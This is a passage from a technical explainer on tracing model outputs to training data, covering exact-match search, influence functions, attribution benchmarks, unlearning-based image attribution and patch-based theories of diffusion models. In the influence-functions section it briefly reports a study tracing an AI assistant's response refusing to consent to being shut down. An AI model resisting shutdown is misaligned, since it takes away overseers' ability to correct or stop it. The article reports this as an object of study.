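That is roughly what happened when the programmer Simon Willison tried the tool. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a conference biography. It wrongly reported that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a different person, and none of the highlighted documents he saw looked relevant. The match may explain why the text reads like a biography, but not where the false claims came from.

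Evidence on how people use the tool is mostly anecdotal like this, but there are better figures on accidental matches. Barmina and colleagues took 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and found 826 of them, in full, in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Some of these matches may come from copies of the volunteers' collection on the web, but the result still shows that a short sentence can match without a model having copied it. When the researchers used everyday sentences that weren't in the data as prompts, the longest match in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, depending on the model. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, researchers usually accept an output as evidence of memorisation only if it is at least 50 tokens long.

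Rare phrases are more informative, but they also turn up in human writing. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University, which examined popular self-published novels. The group counted phrases that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's web data. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in books with substantial AI-written passages, and 37.2% in books with none that a detector could find. The difference is real but small, and a single match proves little because the figure is high even for apparently human books. Chakrabarty calls these matches "circumstantial evidence".

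### What exact matching misses

If a model learned about the Space Needle from a page that says "Seattle put up the tower for its world's fair in 1962", OLMoTrace won't connect the page to the model's differently worded reply. Some newer tools search more loosely. SoftMatcha 2, for example, allows for replaced, added or missing words. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings instead of wording. These methods would catch more paraphrases, but they still only measure how similar the texts are.

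Skills are even harder to trace through shared words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that for translation, poetry or reasoning, exact matches don't explain how a model combined what it learned from several sources. Researchers can still use open data to study skills, but with other methods. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the team traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training data and found that dialogue-heavy writing had an outsized influence. A reply about why a friend is upset might be heavily influenced by thousands of novels without repeating a distinctive phrase from any of them.

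Even when a fact is simple, a model may not have learned it from the pages that state it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that BM25 was better than gradient-based methods at finding documents that state a fact. But documents that don't state the fact can also influence the model's answer.

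## Influence functions: estimating which documents taught a model a fact

Influence functions estimate how much each training document influenced an output, without retraining the model. These estimates are hard to check because in an ordinary training set nobody knows which documents taught the model a given fact.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a model on invented facts. They knew which documents stated each fact, so they could count how many of those documents a method found. Using this test, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they found serious failures in several well-known methods and two changes that fix many of them.

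### From a removed document to a score

Suppose a model trained on N documents answers a question, which researchers call the query. Without a document z, training would have produced slightly different parameters, which would give the answer a slightly different probability. An influence function estimates the change in the parameters, then uses it to estimate the change in the answer's probability.

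Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all N documents, so each document has a weight of 1/N. If the weight of z rises by a small amount ε, the best parameters move by about

−ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the document gradient, the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. The minus sign is there because giving z more weight moves the parameters the opposite way, towards a lower loss on z. H is the Hessian, a table of the average loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movement in directions where the loss on the other documents would rise steeply and enlarges it in directions where that loss would barely change. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this as the "resistance" of the other training examples.

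The query gradient, ∇L(q), describes how the loss on the answer changes as the parameters move. Multiplying it by the movement gives the change in that loss. Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, so the minus signs cancel and the loss on the answer rises by about

(1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Because the loss is −log p, this estimates log p(y | D) − log p(y | D without z), the definition of influence used earlier. The factor 1/N is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking and most methods drop it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that a positive score means removing the example should make the model less confident in its answer, and a negative score means the reverse.

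An example with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. Let the query gradient be (1, 1), and let documents A and B have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the Hessian, both documents score 1. Now suppose the average loss has a curvature of 10 in the first parameter and 0.1 in the second. The inverses are 0.1 and 10, so A scores 0.1 and B scores 10. B scores higher because changing the second parameter raises the loss on the other documents much less, so B can move it much further than A can move the first.

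### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

A Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. Yu and colleagues trained only 129.9 million parameters for attribution, a small fraction of their model, but the full Hessian for those parameters would still have had about 17 quadrillion entries. Nobody can invert a matrix of that size, so the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a curvature matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices that have two million entries in total. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by measuring the curvature along its main directions.

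TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses the gradients instead. The published version reduces each gradient to 4,000 random combinations of its entries, then builds a matrix from the compressed document gradients. That matrix has only 16 million entries, but the compression discards information that may distinguish one document from another.

### From handwritten digits to language models

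Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks. They first tested them on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits. For one image that the classifier got wrong, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and removed each in turn, retraining the classifier each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This is about the strongest evidence available in this field, but it comes from a model for which training has a single best solution.

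*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One example traced a response in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short runs of words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but otherwise had little to do with it. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models seemed to be influenced by passages with a related meaning even when the wording was different.

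The same team found that a passage had much influence only if it mentioned the subject of the prompt before the subject of the answer. So a page stating that Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie would probably score close to zero for the prompt "Marie Curie was born in".

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged a more basic problem, which is that influence functions had often failed in earlier studies to match the results of retraining a neural network. The derivation assumes that training reached a unique best set of parameters, but developers stop training language models before that point, and many different sets of parameters would do equally well. Under these conditions, the score estimates only how the finished model would respond to slightly more or less weight on a document while its parameters and outputs stay close to where they are. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation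 against this narrower quantity and left open how well the quantity reflects training from the start.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* extended the search to a whole pretraining corpus. A Google DeepMind team applied a method called TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. TrackStar compresses the gradients and scales them to the same length so that long, irrelevant passages don't dominate the results. The team couldn't retrain the model for each fact, so it trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The average increase was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for those found by BM25, the word search that OLMoTrace uses for ranking.

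Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved suggest that a model's correct answer can be a guess. When prompted for where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name.

### Invented facts with known sources

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on two kinds of invented facts.

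In the first task, function bindings, each fact pairs a made-up function with the made-up value it always returns. For example, f7 returns v7 for any number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated software tests. The test questions have the form "The output of f7(67) is", and the training documents contain neither that phrase nor the numbers used in the questions.

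In the second task, routing rules, the model must apply a rule. In one case, a depot sends luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other luggage to the Cedar queue, and three other properties make no difference. The documents give worked examples with suitcases and bags, while the question is about a valise with a new combination of properties.

The team varied the number of documents that state each fact (the "redundancy") from 1 to 50 for functions and from 3 to 50 for rules. For functions, it also tested adding one distractor per document. A distractor copies the form of the question but concerns another function, as in "The output of g7(12) is v7". The main experiments used 50 facts and 200 questions. The team trained three models in each setting, each with the documents in a different random order.

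Counting a highly ranked distractor as a mistake seems fair. Although distractors end in the right value, the team's accuracy figures suggest that they don't help the model answer. With at least five documents per fact, models trained without distractors answered every function question correctly, while those trained with them averaged between 78% and 99%.

### Redundancy, distractors and word search

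Recall measures how many of the documents stating a fact a method ranks at the top. If 50 documents state the fact, recall is the share of them in the method's top 50. On the function task without distractors, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. TrackStar's never exceeded 0.22. With distractors, TRAK's recall was almost zero at every number of documents per fact. On the routing rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

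TRAK's recall fell sharply as redundancy increased, partly because of how much its published version compresses each gradient. A version that keeps 126,976 numbers per gradient still had a recall of 0.51 with 50 documents per fact. The team also fixed training at roughly 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of having more documents per fact from the effect of repeating each document less often.

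BM25 found nearly everything, with an average recall of 1.00 on functions, 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 on routing rules. It also needed much less computing. Searching 5,000 documents took a few seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler scores took about 39 hours on a specialised one.

But the benchmark gives word search an advantage. The string "f7" appears in the question and in every document about f7, but in no document about another function. Each routing rule likewise has its own set of property words. Real facts rarely have a unique label, and many pages paraphrase them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that the text clearly linked the question to the document and the gradient methods failed to detect the link.

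### Two repairs

To see why the methods failed, the team split each document's score into scores for single tokens. The tokens that stated the fact often had low scores, and the reason lies in the loss. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, −log p for a correct token with probability p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)]. Differentiating both gives

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

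Under cross-entropy, a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, while one predicted at 0.5 keeps half. A model that has learned that f7 returns v7 will predict v7 very confidently, so cross-entropy almost erases the gradient of the token that matters most. The first fix is to compute each document's gradient from the log-odds instead.

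The second repair was to average the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The documents about functions are about 240 tokens long on average, and only a few of those tokens contain the fact, so averaging over the whole document mixes their scores with a lot of noise.

The two repairs work best together. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients and leaves out the Hessian, had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The table gives average recall before and after the repairs. TRAK has no scores for single tokens, so it could use only the log-odds repair.

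| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product without Hessian | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 (no repair) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Among the six methods compatible with both repairs, the average gain across the three settings ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the simple gradient product.

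Distractors caused trouble partly because they are short, at about 12 tokens each. Dividing by length barely reduces their scores but heavily cuts a normal document's score. Summing the log-odds scores of all tokens, instead of averaging them, raised the simple gradient product from 0.05 to 0.85 with distractors. When documents differ greatly in length, it is probably better to address this problem before working on the Hessian.

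The log-odds score no longer follows from the derivation above, because developers train with cross-entropy. It may still work because a document that taught the model a fact early in training can have only a small loss gradient in the finished model. The TrackStar team had concluded the opposite, that ordinary loss gradients work best. However, they attributed much of TRAK's poor performance to a correction applied to whole examples instead of single tokens. Yu and colleagues work token by token, so the two results may be compatible.

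### Removing the documents and retraining

Recall measures only whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. To test influence, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, a set of about 1.6 million training examples made from Wikipedia sentences, with labels showing which examples state each fact. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model, chose 50 facts it had learned, removed the 11,522 examples that a method ranked highest for those facts, and retrained. A larger fall in accuracy means the method found more of the examples the model needed.

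| How the team chose the examples to remove | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, with both repairs | 28% | 46 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |

These figures are the paper's most important result. They come from a counterfactual test in which models were retrained without the selected examples, and are averaged over eight retrained models for TRAK and EK-FAC and three for the last two rows. Removing every example labelled as stating the facts lowered the model's score by only 9 points. Removing the examples chosen by the repaired EK-FAC lowered it by 46, even though most of the labelled examples stayed in the training data. Some sentences that imply a fact may be unlabelled, but there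 would have to be a great many of them to explain the difference.

Removing the sets chosen with log-odds also cut accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points, but barely affected unrelated facts. Some of the influential examples therefore seem to have taught the model how to answer a type of question, such as which country a person comes from. Such examples may not help someone who wants to know where one claim came from, even if they did influence the answer.

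### Fine-tuning is not pretraining

The benchmark's models learned a few dozen facts from at most a few thousand documents, in a short final stage of training. A pretraining corpus has billions of documents, and a method that works on thousands may fail at that scale. The TrackStar team tested how well TRAK could pick out the right sentence from a set of candidates. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right sentence always comes first, fell from 0.401 with about 300 candidates to 0.001 with 19.6 million.

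Fine-tuning also damaged the model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the original Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5%, while the three fine-tuned versions that the team tested scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. A model damaged this much while learning invented functions may store them differently from how a normal model stores facts. The benchmark's answers are also single tokens, so the results may not apply to paragraph-length answers. The retraining experiment used real facts, but it also tested only fine-tuning.

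### Skills that rest on many documents

Some outputs don't come from a small set of sources. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematics questions. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, it scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents for 40 questions of each type.

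For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematics questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was in the sample. A document that was influential for one question about the slope of a line was usually influential for other slope questions too, even though the questions used different numbers. The top documents included formulas and code for calculating a slope. Each document also had less influence on the mathematics questions than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

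Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of looking up answers. This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with the idea that an explanation should name a source. If thousands of documents each contributed a little to a skill, a list of the ten most influential leaves out nearly all of the cause.

The team looked at only three narrow types of problem and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what the models had read. It checked its method by retraining on fine-tuning data, and found that removing the documents with the highest scores reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. It did not run this check on pretraining data, so the pretraining results depend on approximations that nobody has tested at that scale.

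### Two alternatives from 2026

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate which training passages influenced an output by making two copies of the model. They briefly train one copy to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely, which is a form of unlearning. Then they measure the loss of every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size of the difference. They assume that if learning the output changes how well the model predicts a passage, the passage probably influenced the output.

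This method doesn't need a gradient for each training passage, and it can trace style as well as facts. For text generated from a line of a nineteenth-century novel, the top result was another battle scene from the same book. When the team retrained its model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, the loss on the generated text rose more than when it removed the top passages from BM25 or TrackStar. Retraining is the right kind of test, but this one covered only four generated texts and a small model trained on 2 million tokens. The method needs two full passes over the training data for each output, which the team considers impractical for industrial models. Because the ranking leaves out the sign of the difference, it doesn't show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

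*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trains a separate model, a ranker, to recognise the source of an answer. The researchers wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and further trained nine language models on them. For each article they also made "anti-documents", which cover the same topic in similar words but lack the facts needed for the answer. They trained the ranker on answers with known sources, then tested it on articles it had not seen in training.

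A correct source appeared in the ranker's top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven text-search methods in each setting. The ranker's figure was 77.2% for direct questions but only 17.7% for indirectly worded ones. This test is harder than the one with invented functions because the team deliberately reduced the overlap in wording that helps word search. The eleven methods included neither BM25 nor influence functions, so we can't tell from these results which approach is best. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but doesn't establish that it caused the answer. They didn't test for causation by removing the top documents and retraining.

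## Tracing a generated image to its training images

Berdoz and colleagues traced text by making a model unlearn its own output. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues had already tried this on images in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024). They made an image generator unlearn a picture it had produced, then looked for the training images it had become worse at reconstructing.

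The influence of training data is easier to test for images than for text in one respect: two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same starting noise, even if they were trained separately. A researcher can therefore remove some training images, retrain the model, generate the picture again from the same noise and see what changed.

A more ambitious approach predicts the image itself with a formula that combines the training images and the noise. This works surprisingly well for small models and helps explain why image generators produce anything new.

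### Making a model forget its own picture

To find the training images that most influenced a generated image, Wang and colleagues made the trained model unlearn the generated image once, then checked the effect on every training image. Finding the most influential set exactly would have required retraining the model without each possible set of training images in turn. Making the model unlearn one training image at a time and checking the effect on the output takes less computation than that, but it still needs a separate round of unlearning for every training image.

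Let θ₀ be the model's original parameters, ẑ the generated image with its prompt, and N the number of training images. The new parameters are

θ = θ₀ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ)

Unlearning raises the loss on the generated image by moving the parameters along the gradient of that loss, the opposite direction from ordinary training. The step size is α. The Fisher information matrix, F, plays the same role as the Hessian in an influence function, and the inverse of F shrinks changes that would damage the rest of what the model has learned.

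Each training image z then gets the score

score(z) = L(z, θ) − L(z, θ₀)

The score is the rise in the model's loss on z. If the loss on a photo of a bus goes from 0.10 to 0.13, the photo scores 0.03. F should keep the scores of most unrelated photos close to zero.

It may seem odd that forgetting an output should reveal its sources. But for a small step, the score is approximately

(α/N) · ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ)

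and this has the same value if z and ẑ change places. So, to this approximation, forgetting the output harms the bus photo exactly as much as forgetting the bus photo would harm the output. The method doesn't rely entirely on the approximation, since it measures the actual loss after the step.

When Wang and colleagues left out F and only raised the loss on the generated image, the training images they found were no more influential than random ones. They also got better results by changing only some of the weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture.

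The same procedure can trace part of a picture. For a generated image of a motorcycle beside a stop sign, the team unlearned only the pixels around each object and found different training images for each.

### Removing the images and retraining

The team tested the method on a model trained on MSCOCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photos. It generated 110 images and ranked the training photos for each. It then removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photos, trained a new model from scratch, and generated the image again from the same prompt and noise. Each method tested required training 330 new models.

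*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, improved the method by replacing a crude version of F, which treats every parameter separately, with the EK-FAC approximation. It also introduced a much faster method, a similarity search trained to imitate the improved method's results. The table gives the average rise in loss on the original picture, in thousandths, and the average squared pixel difference between the old and new pictures, in hundredths.

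| How the team chose the photos to remove | Time per query | Loss, 500 removed | Loss, 1,000 removed | Loss, 4,000 removed | Pixel difference, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 | 4.05 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 11.6 ms | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 | 5.88 |
| D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models | 46.7 s | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 | 7.82 |
| Unlearning, 2024 version | 2.28 hours | 5.57 | 6.75 | 9.78 | 6.07 |
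| Unlearning with EK-FAC | 2.28 hours | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 | 7.54 |
| Learned similarity search | 18.7 ms | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 | 6.27 |

Removing 500 random photos raises the loss by about 3.5, and so does removing 4,000. Most of that rise must therefore come from retraining itself, so it makes sense to subtract it. After this subtraction, unlearning with EK-FAC has an effect of 2.3 for 500 photos and 7.2 for 4,000. Because the effect keeps growing with the number of photos removed, thousands of photos seem to have contributed to a typical picture.

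Unlearning with EK-FAC does best on loss, while D-TRAK does slightly better on pixel difference, by less than the margin of error. Visual similarity takes no account of the model, but for these pictures it is still a useful, though incomplete, guide to influence. With 4,000 photos removed, it achieves about 63% of the effect of unlearning with EK-FAC.

Some of the change in any single picture is noise, because the new pictures differ noticeably from the old ones even when the removed photos are chosen at random. Their average similarity is then 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical content. Wang and colleagues also point out that scoring each photo separately, as these methods do, can miss photos that matter only in combination.

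### From two hours to a fraction of a second

The unlearning step is quick. Most of the two hours goes to measuring the loss of every training photo under the changed model, which has to be repeated for each generated picture. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so an attribution this slow could cost far more than the picture sells for.

To speed this up, the team generated 5,000 pictures from other MSCOCO prompts. For each one, it found the 10,000 most similar training photos and ranked them by unlearning with EK-FAC, which gave 50 million rankings. It then trained a small network on top of an existing image encoder and an existing caption encoder. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the team trained it to make a generated picture's numbers most similar to those of the photos that unlearning ranked highest. The team also mixed in some unrelated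 photos, ranked last, so that the network would learn to rank such photos low.

To trace a new picture, the search computes the picture's numbers and compares them with the stored numbers for the training photos. On MSCOCO this takes 18.7 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the time needed to generate the picture. After subtracting the effect of removing random photos, removing the 500 photos the search picks affects loss 76% as much as removing the 500 picked by unlearning with EK-FAC. With 4,000 photos, the figure is 81%. Training the search helps less when the effect is measured by pixel difference, and with 1,000 photos removed, the trained search does no better on this measure than the same encoders without training.

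The search learns only the ranking of the photos, so its results don't show whether a picture depends heavily on ten photos or slightly on ten thousand. It also copies any mistakes in the unlearning method.

The team then applied the search to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used text-to-image model, and to LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million images with text. LAION's datasets are a common source of training data for image generators. The creators of LAION-400M filtered it with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its text. Queries took a few seconds.

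Nobody ran the retraining test on Stable Diffusion, because each query would have required training the model again from scratch. Computing unlearning scores for all 400 million images would also have taken too long, about 320 days per query on one processor at the speed measured on MSCOCO. The team instead used CLIP to find 100,000 candidates for each generated image and scored only those.

The Stable Diffusion results therefore show how well the fast search imitates the slow method, not whether the slow method is right. There is some reason to doubt the slow method, because image features predicted its rankings better on MSCOCO once they had been trained, but on Stable Diffusion the search needed text features to do well. Captions may really matter more in the larger model, or unlearning may favour images with similar captions whether or not they influenced the output, and only retraining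 could show which.

### Faster and broader tests in 2026

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) objects that a change in loss doesn't necessarily mean a change in the picture. To measure the effect on the picture more directly, its method, TID, adds noise to the generated image and estimates how differently the model would remove that noise if a given training image had been missing from its data. A second method, TIDE, learns to reproduce TID's rankings from signals that the image generator already computes, so it needs no separate image encoder.

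The team tested both on three datasets. It removed the top 2% of training images for every picture in a batch, retrained the model and generated the pictures again. The scores below measure how well the resulting changes could be told apart from changes after removing random images, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MSCOCO (captioned photos) |
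|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| MUCS, a newer unlearning method | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

For paintings, this is a large improvement over visual similarity, which barely beats chance. For MSCOCO, the only dataset here with text prompts, TIDE's lead over visual similarity is smaller than the margin of error. The team removed images for the whole batch at once, so a picture may also have changed because of images removed for another picture.

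TIDE answers a query in milliseconds, so speed is no longer the main obstacle on datasets of this size. In principle, the definition behind TID also covers models like Qwen-Image, which predict a direction from noise to picture, but the team tested only one type of diffusion model. TIDE must also be trained again for each model and dataset. There is still no retraining test on a model the size of Stable Diffusion.

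Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, tried to trace the subject, style and background of a generated image separately. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 images that each illustrated one of these, such as the Pokémon Bulbasaur, blacklight painting or a beach. Gradients from different parts of the network were best at finding the training images for each. This could help someone trace a style regardless of the subject. But the team counted every matching image as a true source, so the experiment measures whether a method finds images from the right category, not which images affected the output.

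*FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) combines visual similarity with a database of painters, movements and teachers, without using the model at all. It reports better results on ArtBench than with similarity alone. A method like this risks favouring explanations that make sense to an art historian, whether or not the model relied on the same connections.

### Why a perfect model would only copy

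All of these methods look for the sources of a finished image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) instead predicts the generated image from the training images.

Their theory begins with a puzzle. Because a diffusion model's loss is a squared error, its best guess at the clean picture behind a noisy one is an average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to be behind the noise. Let p be the noisy picture, u a training image, and a the share of signal, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. The weight of u is proportional to

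exp(−‖p − √a · u‖² / 2(1 − a))

The double bars measure the distance between the two pictures, so the closest training images get the largest weights. If the noise happens to be slightly closer to one training image than to the others, the model moves the picture towards that image. This increases the image's weight, so the model moves the picture even closer to it. By the end, that image has all the weight and the output is an exact copy of it.

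A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore never generate a new image. Real models do generate new images, so they must fall short of that minimum in a useful way.

### Patches from different images

Kamb and Ganguli argue that many image generators can't compute the perfect solution because of how they are built. They studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across a picture. These networks are restricted by locality, meaning that at each step a pixel's update depends only on a small patch around it. They are also restricted by translation equivariance, meaning that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs, so if the input moves three pixels to the left, the output does too.

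The best solution under these restrictions has almost the same formula, except that p is now a small patch of the noisy picture and u is any patch of the same size from any position in any training image. Each pixel moves towards a weighted average of the centres of those training patches. Distant parts of the picture change independently, so one corner can end up matching a patch from one photo and the opposite corner a patch from another.

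The simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white. Black pixels have the value −1 and white pixels have the value 1. If the share of signal has reached 0.2 and the nine noisy values in a 3×3 patch add up to 2, the formula gives the white patch a weight of about 90%, so the central pixel gets lighter. Where the nine values add up to −2, the central pixel gets darker. A perfect model would instead add up the values of the whole picture, use the same weights for every pixel, and end with one of the two training images.

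Kamb and Ganguli proved that, in this example, every pixel in a finished picture is black or white and matches the majority colour of its 3×3 patch. This rules out a lone black pixel on a white background, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are white. A black stripe two rows thick is allowed, because every black pixel has at least six black pixels in its patch, counting itself. If the edges wrap around, about 4.9 million arrangements of horizontal stripes satisfy the rule in a picture 32 pixels high, although the model learned from only two images.

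With real photos, the patches contain edges, fur or sky. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they have to fit together. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

### How well the formula predicts real outputs

Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. They measured the match with r², which is 1 when the predicted and actual pixel values agree perfectly. For the best convolutional network on each of four datasets, they report median values between 0.94 and 0.96. The reported median for CIFAR10 is 0.95, but their more detailed results give 0.90. A formula based on whole images, which can only copy training images, did far worse.

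This is an unusually demanding test because the formula has to predict individual pictures, including pictures unlike anything in the training data. To set the formula's patch size, Kamb and Ganguli had to measure how large an area each pixel depends on at each step in the network. This area starts large and shrinks. With the patch sizes set, the training images and the noise were enough to predict most of the output.

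The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Models trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula often did too when it started from the same noise. In the last steps, each pixel depends only on a patch about five pixels wide, which is too small to show how many legs the trousers already have. This explains the error better than a list of training images could, because the error can occur even if no training image shows three-legged trousers.

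Many image generators also have attention layers, which break the locality assumption by letting distant parts of a picture affect each other. On a CIFAR10 model with attention, the formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that can only copy. The model's picture often looked like a tidied version of the predicted mosaic, with a recognisable object where the formula had produced a jumble. Kamb and Ganguli leave open how attention does this.

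### Does locality come from the network or the data?

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that models rely on nearby pixels because nearby pixels in photos tend to be alike, whereas other researchers credit the network's design. They calculated the best possible linear denoiser, a much simpler method with no convolutional layers, and found that it relied on nearby pixels in a similar way.

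*Locality in Image Diffusion Models* also reports that a model trained on centred faces uses distant pixels when they are informative, for example using one eye to help draw the other. The team changed the training images in ways people couldn't see, and this made the trained model rely on distant pixels the team had chosen. This is a good counterfactual test, and it shows that the training data can determine which pixels a model relies on.

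A network's design can still matter. One of Kamb and Ganguli's networks could use at most a 17×17 area of a 32×32 picture at each step, and no training data could have changed that. Trained on the same set of faces, it drew less orderly faces than a network whose design let it use the whole picture. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes architecture as setting the range of solutions a network can learn, and the training procedure as selecting one of them. This description is compatible with the data mattering too. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) accepts the argument that locality comes mainly from the data, and changes the training procedure to suppress excessive correlations between pixels.

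The two formulas are more alike than the dispute suggests. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes Lukoianov and colleagues' formula as also a weighted average of training images, with separate weights for each pixel. It uses correlations in the data to choose which other pixels to compare, whereas Kamb and Ganguli's formula uses a patch size measured from a trained network and can move patches to new positions. Lukoianov and colleagues report that their formula matches a trained network better than earlier ones did. If so, the training data explains even more of the output than Kamb and Ganguli claimed.

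### Using patches to trace a picture

The patch weights may also help find a generated image's sources. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) add noise to a generated image, divide it into overlapping patches and use a formula like Kamb and Ganguli's to weight every patch in the training data. They score each training image by adding up its 100 highest weights for each patch of the generated image, then averaging over several noise levels. The method does not use the model, and it can show which part of a training image matches which part of the generated one.

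To check the scores, the team trained models on 64 random halves of the training data and tested how well the scores predicted differences in the models' loss on a generated picture. Perfect predictions would score 100% and useless ones about 0%. On faces from CelebA, the patch method scored 13.9%, compared with 3.0% for CLIP similarity and 16.8% for D-TRAK, which uses the model's gradients. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 7.4%, 1.7% and 11.1%. The patch method is much better than CLIP similarity, but even D-TRAK predicts only a small part of the variation.

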